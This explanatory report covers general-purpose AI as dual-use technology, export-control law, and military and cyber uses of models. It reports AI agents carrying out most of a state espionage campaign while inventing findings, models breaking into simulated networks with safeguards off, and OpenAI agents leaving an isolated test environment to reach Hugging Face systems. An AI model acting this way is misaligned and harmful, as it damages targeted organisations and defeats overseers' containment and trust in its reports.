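# Advanced AI as a dual-use technology and the effort to keep it from rival states

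## What makes general-purpose AI a dual-use technology, and how can it spread?

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Governments have regulated trade in dual-use goods for decades because a rival state can buy a machine tool or a chemical on the open market and use it to make weapons. General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, are a newer example. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and other data, which enables them to do many kinds of task. A company can use a model to write software or answer customers, and an armed force can use the same model to sort intelligence reports or help plan an operation.

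Several governments therefore treat the most capable models, the chips that train and run them, and the knowledge behind them as strategic goods, and try to deny them to rivals. Most of these controls are American, because the United States and its allies hold most of the supply points, and their main target is China. China also has its own controls. In June 2026, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described how China had restricted critical minerals in response to American limits on technology and, later, American tariffs.

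### The legal definition

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind American controls on commercial goods with possible military uses, defines dual-use items as those with "civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, reads this as broad enough to cover many sales of AI, and notes that the drafters kept it broad on purpose, with China in mind. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. The glossary of its regulations under the act, *Part 772*, defines dual-use items more simply as those with "both commercial and military or proliferation applications".

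Definitions this wide exclude very little. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. Officials must therefore also list the specific items that require a licence, and for physical goods they often use measurements to specify them.

Export controls on machine tools use measurable limits, so an exporter and a customs officer can both check with a measuring instrument whether a tool is covered. These tools cut metal under computer control, and the more precisely they position the cutter, the more useful they are for making weapon parts. One American entry, in Florida International University's *List of ECCNs Subject to Part 744 Regulations*, covers tools that position to better than 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) along any linear axis. A British schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related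 goods and technology*, sets a limit of 30 micrometres for tools outside the main control list and names the international standard for measuring it. For another class of tool, the builder tests five machines of a model and averages the results for each axis. In the version of this rule that the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes, a builder whose model falls outside the limit by 0.7 micrometres or less must reaffirm its accuracy every 18 months.

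No comparable measurement exists for a general-purpose model. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used to train it. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, notes that a White House executive order of October 2023 used this figure to decide which models developers had to report, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ widely in what they can do. Military use also requires no physical change. An officer can type a different question into the same chatbot. An engineer can connect the model to a feed of satellite images, or train it a little further on military examples, and it remains an ordinary computer file.

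### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe compared twenty-four technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era, to explain why states have managed to agree on limits for some dual-use technologies but not others. They traced much of the difference to two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether its development follows a separate path, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable pattern, and how quickly an owner could convert the civilian version to military use. Warships were easy to distinguish from merchant ships because they carried large guns and heavy armour and shipyards built them by a different process, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors.

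Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and how little each further use costs. It matters because inspecting a widely used technology reveals much more than the inspection is meant to check. Inspectors who visit a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn how the commercial ones are designed and roughly how many military drones the country could build in a war.

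A technology can still be controlled if it scores badly on only one of these measures, as nuclear technology shows. Its distinguishability is low, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But its integration is also low. Nuclear work has few uses and is separate from other industry, so states could accept international inspectors without opening up the rest of their economies or militaries. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". Drones, cyber weapons and space systems fall into it, and states reached almost no agreements on them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration rejected Soviet proposals on anti-satellite weapons partly because spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites, and inspections to check for this ability would have revealed secrets about American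 military and civilian space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that AI will end up in the dead zone too. AI is not one of their twenty-four cases, but the way developers build models supports the prediction. Chips and data look the same whatever their purpose. In Hickey's example, computing power that a laboratory sets aside for climate modelling can also run simulations for military planners. Civilian and military models can also share nearly all of their development. A developer first trains a model on vast general data (pre-training) and then adjusts it on a much smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Only the fine-tuning need differ for a military customer, and because it is cheap, a civilian model can be converted quickly.

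Observers can learn more once a model is deployed, at least when it is built into special equipment. Hickey rates the distinguishability of military hardware as high, software as medium and algorithms as very low. Older military software was easier to assess because it had narrow uses. Aegis, an American missile defence system, could stop short- and medium-range missiles but did poorly at other tasks. Hickey recounts that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles. Rivals can't get the same reassurance from a general-purpose model, though they still can from the missiles and radars around it.

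Integration is high for general-purpose AI models almost by definition. Hickey cites research that found applications built on them could help with around half of the tasks in the economy.

The theory concerns agreements between rivals, in which each side must let the other inspect it. Export control needs no such consent because the exporting government can refuse a licence on its own, so the fear of revealing secrets to inspectors mostly does not apply. But an official reviewing an export must still judge what the buyer will do with it, and low distinguishability makes that judgement unreliable. High integration makes a mistaken refusal more harmful, since the buyer may well be a hospital or a bank.

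The reliability of this judgement also depends on the country. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that when governments assess a technology, they also consider how far a country's private firms answer to the state and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. Where both ties are strong, a customer's civilian purpose gives little assurance that the technology will stay out of military use. Kot uses this to explain a change in American policy. From the 1990s, officials approved dual-use exports to China for civilian ends and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As they lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, they moved to countrywide restrictions, above all the October 2022 limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

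American officials presented the 2022 rules as a limit on China's military modernisation, while some analysts saw an attempt to stop China from becoming an economic equal. It is hard to tell from the rules alone which interpretation is right, because the same chips have both military and economic uses, and restricting them affects both. Kot's argument rests on a single case, and Kot concedes that the thesis may overstate the contrast between American and Chinese capitalism.

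### What a model needs, and how a rival can get it

Even if a government cannot tell a model's uses apart, it can still try to keep rival states from getting what they need to build one. Hickey names computing power (compute), data and algorithms as the three main inputs. All three depend on skilled people, and compute also depends on electricity.

Some of these inputs are easier to withhold than others. Much of the data comes from the public internet. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI observed in 2026 that developers usually share the basic learning algorithms as open source. The leading companies keep the details of their own methods secret, but people who know those details can change employers. Compute is the most physical of the three inputs. The most advanced chips are made with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits using light of very short wavelength. In 2024, only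 one company, ASML, could make these machines. Hickey considers compute the most promising input to monitor, but restricting it is imprecise because having fewer chips reduces both civilian and military capacity.

Training turns the inputs into weights, the numbers that a model learns. The files that store them are small enough, relative to their value, that a thief could move them without being easily detected. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model without the original data, methods or staff. A rival state can therefore acquire the capability in several ways, and what it obtains depends heavily on which one it uses.

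| Route | What the rival gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Hardware under its own control | Data, methods, engineers, electricity |
| Making chips | A supply that no foreign government can cut off | Chipmaking machines and long experience, then everything a buyer of chips needs |
| Renting chips | Computing power over a network, for as long as the provider allows | Data, methods, engineers |
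| Using a finished model | Answers, but no copy of the model | An account, which the provider can close |
| Downloading open weights | A permanent copy of a model whose developer has released it | Enough chips to run it |
| Stealing weights | A permanent copy of a model whose developer has kept it closed | A way into the developer's systems, and enough chips |
| Distilling | A model of its own with some of another model's abilities, trained on that model's answers | Many such answers, and chips for training |
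| Hiring and learning | Methods, from experienced staff, published research or study abroad | Chips and data |

A state with limited access to one route can rely more on another. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes exceptionally large amounts of computing, so a state with a modest stock of chips gains most from the routes that don't require training. Of the items in the table, only chips and the machines that make them have to pass through customs.

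### The machinery of export control

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending an item or technical knowledge to certain places, users or uses. Bromley and Maletta distinguish export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation and security, from sanctions, which target one state or user to change its behaviour. They add that the aims of the two have become harder to tell apart. Many countries base their control lists on those of four informal groups of supplier states, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods.

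In the United States, three departments divide the work, as Cremean sets out. The Treasury enforces sanctions, the State Department licenses exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department, through BIS, licenses commercial goods that could contribute to weapons. The core of BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations, is the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives one of ten categories of goods, and the letter after it gives the kind of item: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology (technical know-how). The 9-micrometre machine tool has the code 2B991, production equipment in the category of materials processing. A separate chart shows which destinations require a licence for which reasons. Before BIS adds an emerging technology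 to the list, the 2018 act requires the government to consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development at home, and whether a control would limit its spread.

Goods outside the list can still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with them, such as building missiles (end-use rules), or because of who the buyer is (end-user rules). BIS publishes the names of many restricted buyers on its Entity List.

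"Export" also covers more than shipment. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical information or source code to a foreign colleague in the same office, the rules treat this as an export to the colleague's country, called a "deemed export". Export controls therefore apply inside laboratories and company offices.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is, with certain exceptions, no longer subject to the export regulations once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. A subscription open to anyone or a copy in a public library is enough. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download will therefore generally have taken them out of the regulations. The end-use and end-user rules then no longer apply either, because they cover only items subject to the regulations.

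### Two models and two legal tests

In a paper for SIPRI, Brockmann examines whether the existing lists already cover a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. Authorities may class such a model as software or as technology, and a different test applies to each. Unless an entry names it, software needs a licence if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs one if it is "required" for the listed item to reach its controlled performance.

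American rules define both terms precisely, and both definitions depend on whether something is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance in question. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains "required" with a hypothetical product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production techniques A, B and C together can reach only 399 megahertz. Adding D and E brings the product to at least 400, so only D and E are "required".

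A garage-door opener illustrates the limits of the term "specially designed". It sends a coded signal that could in principle set off an explosive charge, but its range is short, its coding is simple, and nothing about it is specific to detonators, so it falls outside the entry for detonating equipment. Software can also count as specially designed merely because it is for use in or with a listed item, unless one of six exclusions applies. One exclusion covers software that its maker developed for general purposes, without knowing that it would go into a particular product or type of product.

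Suppose that a contractor builds a model to recognise armoured vehicles in drone pictures, for use in a guided weapon on a military control list. The tests work reasonably well here. SIPRI advises looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. The basic learning algorithm, like techniques A, B and C, has too many other applications to be "required". But the training data consists of pictures of tanks that someone collected, labelled and sorted, and each of these steps makes the intention plainer. The data and the trained weights are like D and E, since the weapon would not find its target without them. The contractor also knew which weapon the software was for, so the general-purpose exclusion does not apply. SIPRI notes that many arms producers label their own data or commission a special set, which makes such models easier to classify.

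Suppose that a foreign defence ministry wants a general chatbot for its planning staff. The chatbot is not peculiar to anything that most entries on the lists describe, so the "required" test has little to apply to. Even if the ministry's command system is itself a listed item, and the chatbot improves it more than any other part does, the chatbot contributes an ability to read, summarise and reason that is equally useful to an insurance company. But American rules say that different products may share the same "required" technology, so wide use alone does not settle the matter, and two licensing officers could reasonably disagree. SIPRI reports that states already differ in how strictly they read "specially designed". The answer is clearer under the American wording of that test, because the developer made the chatbot for everybody and the general-purpose exclusion therefore releases it.

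The ministry can then fine-tune the chatbot on its own documents. The result may well count as software "modified" for a military system, but by then the export has already happened, and the modification takes place inside the rival state at little cost. The tests cover the last and cheapest step but not the pre-training that made it possible.

End-use rules are the remaining option, but the international standard that SIPRI describes is narrow. It covers unlisted software and technology only when they are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, their delivery systems, or military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Neither China nor Russia is under one. National rules can go further, as the American ones do, but they still depend on exporters knowing their customers, and some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters. The rules also depend on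 authorities noticing a transfer, even though a model almost always travels as a file or over a network. Investigators may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

SIPRI proposes that governments state which end uses of AI should trigger controls, publish guidance on the two phrases, and add entries with technical parameters for sensitive applications such as facial recognition. These measures would do more to control the target-recognition model than the chatbot. Brockmann accepts that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

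Cremean found in 2025 that American AI controls applied mainly to hardware, and that the few on software covered only niche models with closed weights. Engineers can measure a chip's performance, as they can a machine tool's, and officials can write it into a control list.

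## What military and intelligence value have these models shown?

The value of a general-purpose model depends on what its user can already do. A criminal gang or terrorist group usually has few specialists, so a model can supply expertise it lacks. Major states already have weapons programmes, intelligence services and trained hackers, so they gain mainly in speed, scale and cost. An intelligence agency can use a model to sort intercepted messages when there are too many for its analysts to read. Models can also help planning staffs compare more courses of action before a deadline, supply commands track shortages across more units, and weapons laboratories write simulation software faster.

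The public evidence for these gains is uneven. Researchers can measure how well models hack fairly reliably, because an attempt to take over a network either succeeds or fails, and companies sometimes disclose real attacks. Armed forces rarely publish how well a model sorts intelligence or plans an operation, so the evidence for those uses is mostly contracts, court records, tenders and research papers. These can show that a force wants or has a model, but seldom how much it helps. Weapons research has the least public evidence.

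### Cyber operations

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that relied on its programming agent, Claude Code. An agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out a series of steps itself. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organizations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

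Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In Anthropic's first example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In its second, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The model therefore worked roughly twenty to thirty minutes for each minute the operator did.

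The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that outside analysts found the group's tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and thought the attacks were new in their coordination and volume. A capable state service could presumably have carried out any one of these intrusions with its own staff. With the model, a few people could pursue thirty organisations at once. But nobody has published what the same operators would have achieved without it, and the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent comes from Anthropic alone. The company could see only what happened on its own model, so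 it may have missed work the group did elsewhere.

Controlled tests show more clearly how quickly the ability has grown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that a full attempt cost about £65 and that no public model finished the attack.

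A model completed a simulated attack the following month. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the same kind of exercise would take a human expert about twenty hours. By July the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten.

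AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and has stronger security controls. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. It published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

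| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months on the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Both successful models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

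Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. Automated security controls were running, but no security staff were watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether the models could stay hidden. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

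How much these conditions matter depends on the attacker. The safeguards will apply to a foreign state that rents the model through an ordinary account, but not to one whose own developer supplies an unrestricted version. The accidental head start resembles some real operations, because an intelligence service may already have a foothold in its target from an earlier break-in or a recruited employee. The lack of defenders is a more serious gap, because spies usually need to go unnoticed for months. In March the NCSC had found the models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect.

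Tests on real software and hardware show the limits of this ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports results on challenges at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

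Real-world attacks have lagged behind the models' test scores. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools did not let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach.

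The NCSC's observation concerns attackers in general, including criminals, who may care more about low cost than about having the best model. States have more reason to want the most capable models, because the networks they most want to enter belong to other governments and arms makers and are generally better defended. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much.

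### Use by American forces

The most detailed public record of military use comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) summarises the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

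The terms for this work were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of its work. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company's representatives in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

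A later court opinion connects Claude with the American operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the role of its technology in the operation. A Pentagon memorandum also included a complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

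These records show that American forces use a civilian company's model for secret work and value it enough to pay for it. They do not show what Claude did in the Venezuelan operation or whether the operation would have gone differently without it.

### Use by the People's Liberation Army

Chinese military use is visible mainly through research papers and tenders. In November 2024 Reuters described one such paper in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. Six researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), fine-tuned an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They made ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions relevant to operational decisions. They reported that it beat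 some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether any unit was using the tool.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, but this had little practical effect because the researchers had their own copy of the model, which Meta could not withdraw. The dataset was tiny by the field's standards, so the paper is better evidence of how easily a military laboratory can adapt an open model than of a strong military system.

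By 2025 the PLA's interest had moved to Chinese models. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Reuters, 2025) draws on a review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen PLA tenders from that year referred to DeepSeek's open-weight models, and only one to Alibaba's Qwen models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could support combat units without a driver. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

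The Xi'an figure measures only the speed of the assessments, not their quality. Tenders record what a unit wants to buy, and Reuters could not confirm that all the products existed. The preference for DeepSeek is still informative, because a force that downloads a domestic model can run it on a closed network without depending on an American provider for access or updates.

The 2025 espionage campaign is still the strongest evidence that a Chinese state group has benefited in practice from advanced AI. The group used a closed American model through ordinary accounts, which Anthropic banned as it found them.

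### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military depends on Anthropic, a supplier that wants a say in how the military uses its models. Throughout its work for the Pentagon, Anthropic's terms had prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new department-wide platform, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept these two.

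Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law was too weak a protection. The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Both sides therefore considered the model useful but differed over who should decide its uses.

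On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without limits. The threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

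The company challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. The MeriTalk news service reported in April that the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic under the narrower statute, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. In June the Commerce Department had ordered the company to seek licences before giving its most advanced models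 to foreigners.

The appeals court ruled the other way in September, by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law that covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no hidden switch to disable the model, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority reasoned that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

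On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

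Sellers of older dual-use goods seldom had this kind of influence. A company that sells a machine tool has little control over it after delivery, and the tool does not need retraining. Anthropic's limits were contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. But a military customer that wants the best model must keep returning to the developer for the next version. States that rely on closed civilian models therefore also depend on the developer, whether domestic or foreign.

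### Reliability, data and organisation

Sceptics doubt that access to the best model decides much in war. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay made an early version of this argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), before chatbots were in wide use. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, the good data and human judgement it must be combined with become more valuable. Both are often scarce in war, because enemies hide and deceive, conditions change, and commanders disagree about which goals to pursue and which risks are worth taking. On this view, AI should help most with routine work such as logistics, and least with command.

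The American record supports part of this argument. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months of vetting, longer than the gap between many model generations. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of one adapted to government work. Anthropic and its partners then had to change how the agency used the model. An armed force that obtains a frontier model must still connect it to secret data, train its staff and decide who answers for mistakes.

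Unreliability is harder to fix through administration. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that capability and reliability are advancing at different rates, and that the gap is itself a risk. They cite the invented findings in the 2025 campaign and an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In their reading, the models pursued the goal they had been given, and the people in charge had failed to enforce any boundaries. The stakes are higher in military use than in testing, because an agent that strays beyond its assigned target could damage a hospital or draw a third country into a conflict.

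The argument is weaker for cyber operations. The goal is usually clear, and the network under attack provides much of the data a model needs, along with quick feedback on whether a step has worked. Much of the work also needs no new equipment. Operators in the 2025 campaign tolerated results the model had invented because checking them took minutes. A targeting officer, by contrast, may discover an error only after a strike.

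Access to the best model also mattered more in the cyber tests than the sceptics' argument would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but two models that followed it within months succeeded in every completed run. AISI cautions that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A state held back by even one generation could have been unable to break into a network like this one, though it could still have attacked the many organisations that neglect basic security. No comparable public test exists for intelligence analysis and planning, so the sceptics' claim that organisation matters more than the model is plausible there but largely unmeasured.

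## Does trying to win the race make it harder to prevent the spread?

If being one model generation behind can make a cyber operation fail, a leading state has reason to build better models quickly and to keep its rivals from getting them. The two aims partly support each other, because it is easier to stay ahead of a rival that has fewer chips. But they also conflict. A company that sells chips abroad earns money to develop the next ones, but the sales also give its customers more computing power. A government that blocks the sales protects its lead for now, but gives the rival a reason to build its own chip industry.

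Three strategies dominate the American debate: deny rivals the technology, sell it so widely that others come to depend on it, or slow the race.

### Denying, selling and restraining

In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds connect the case for denial to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Developers already use models to write code and optimise chips, and models that build their successors without human help may be near. Anthropic and other supporters of denial argue that the United States has limited time to use its larger stock of chips before such models arrive, and that any delay in tightening controls risks giving up the lead to China.

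Denial works only if computing power largely determines how good a country's models are, China cannot replace American chips soon, and officials can stop smuggling and unlicensed rental. Even then, it brings little lasting benefit if AI speeds up research only gradually, because China could use the years of restriction to build an industry that doesn't need American suppliers.

*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) argues for selling American AI abroad. American operating systems and cloud services became world standards because people everywhere wanted to use them. Jamison expects scale to matter even more in AI, since each user gives the developer data and feedback, and other companies build software and expertise around the leading systems. Customers whom Washington turns away will buy from a competitor, which will remain in the market after the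 restriction ends. He wrote after reports that Beijing might tighten export controls on its best models, which he called a misstep the United States could exploit.

Jamison would still deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals. But Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, applied a similar argument to China itself. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's self-reliance, while continued access to American computing power would keep China dependent on it and so give Washington leverage.

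The dependence argument works only if Chinese companies stop or slow their development of substitutes while they can buy American chips. In *US-China*, Scissors (2026) thinks the argument ignores Xi Jinping's demonstrated intent to make China less dependent on the world, and the progress China has already made. A government can let its companies buy the best foreign chips and subsidise domestic ones at the same time.

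The best evidence on this point partly supports both sides. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that China had long wanted to rely less on American technology, but that the controls greatly accelerated the effort and won over Chinese organisations that had been less committed. When the United States cut off chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to domestic makers. Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later, but the urgency in Beijing remained. This supports Huang's argument that controls encourage substitution. But it also suggests that a supplier will find it hard to use a buyer's dependence as leverage, because carrying out the threat persuades the buyer to look elsewhere.

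In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and the most prominent advocate of restraint, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in AI research, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

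Slowing down fails if developers waste the time they gain or if a rival uses that time to overtake them. To guard against rivals, Amodei would combine restraint with denial. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for the United States to pursue cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". As Rhodium Group describes the reasoning, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. The safety plan therefore depends on the controls, and if chips leak to China, Washington must choose between its lead and the extra time for safety work. The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate.

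Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the pace. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### What a sale does to the lead

To see what the dispute over chip sales is about, suppose a leading state has 100 units of computing power, a rival has 10, and the leading state's companies want to sell the rival 10 more.

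| Invented case | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |
| Sale, supply plentiful | 100 | 20 | 5:1 |
| Sale out of the leader's own share | 90 | 20 | 4.5:1 |
| Sale, supply plentiful, and the profits buy the leader 10 units | 110 | 20 | 5.5:1 |
| No sale, but the rival gets 10 units elsewhere | 100 | 20 | 5:1 |
| Sale, supply plentiful, and the rival also gets 10 units elsewhere | 100 | 30 | 3.3:1 |

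Most of the fall in the ratio comes from doubling the rival's stock. Chip scarcity makes a smaller difference, lowering the ratio from 5:1 to 4.5:1, but the leader's own companies would notice losing a tenth of their computing power.

Revenue from the sale does little to restore the ratio. With the rival at 20 units, the leader would need 200 to get back to 10:1, so the sale of 10 units would have to pay for 100 new ones. But if the leader cares about the difference, which was 90 units before the sale, 10 new units are enough to restore it. Two officials could agree on every fact about the sale and still disagree about whether it was wise if one measures the lead as a ratio and the other as a difference. Revenue may also pay for a better chip design, which a count of existing units doesn't include.

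The case for a sale depends largely on what the rival would have had without it. If the rival would have made or smuggled 10 units anyway, the leader gains nothing by refusing the sale and loses the revenue. The dependence argument works only if the sale leaves the rival with less computing power than denial would, which means the 10 units must displace more than 10 units of its own future production. Otherwise the sale can be justified only by the revenue or the leverage, and the leverage is limited because delivered chips keep working, whereas a cloud company that rents out the same chips can end the rental.

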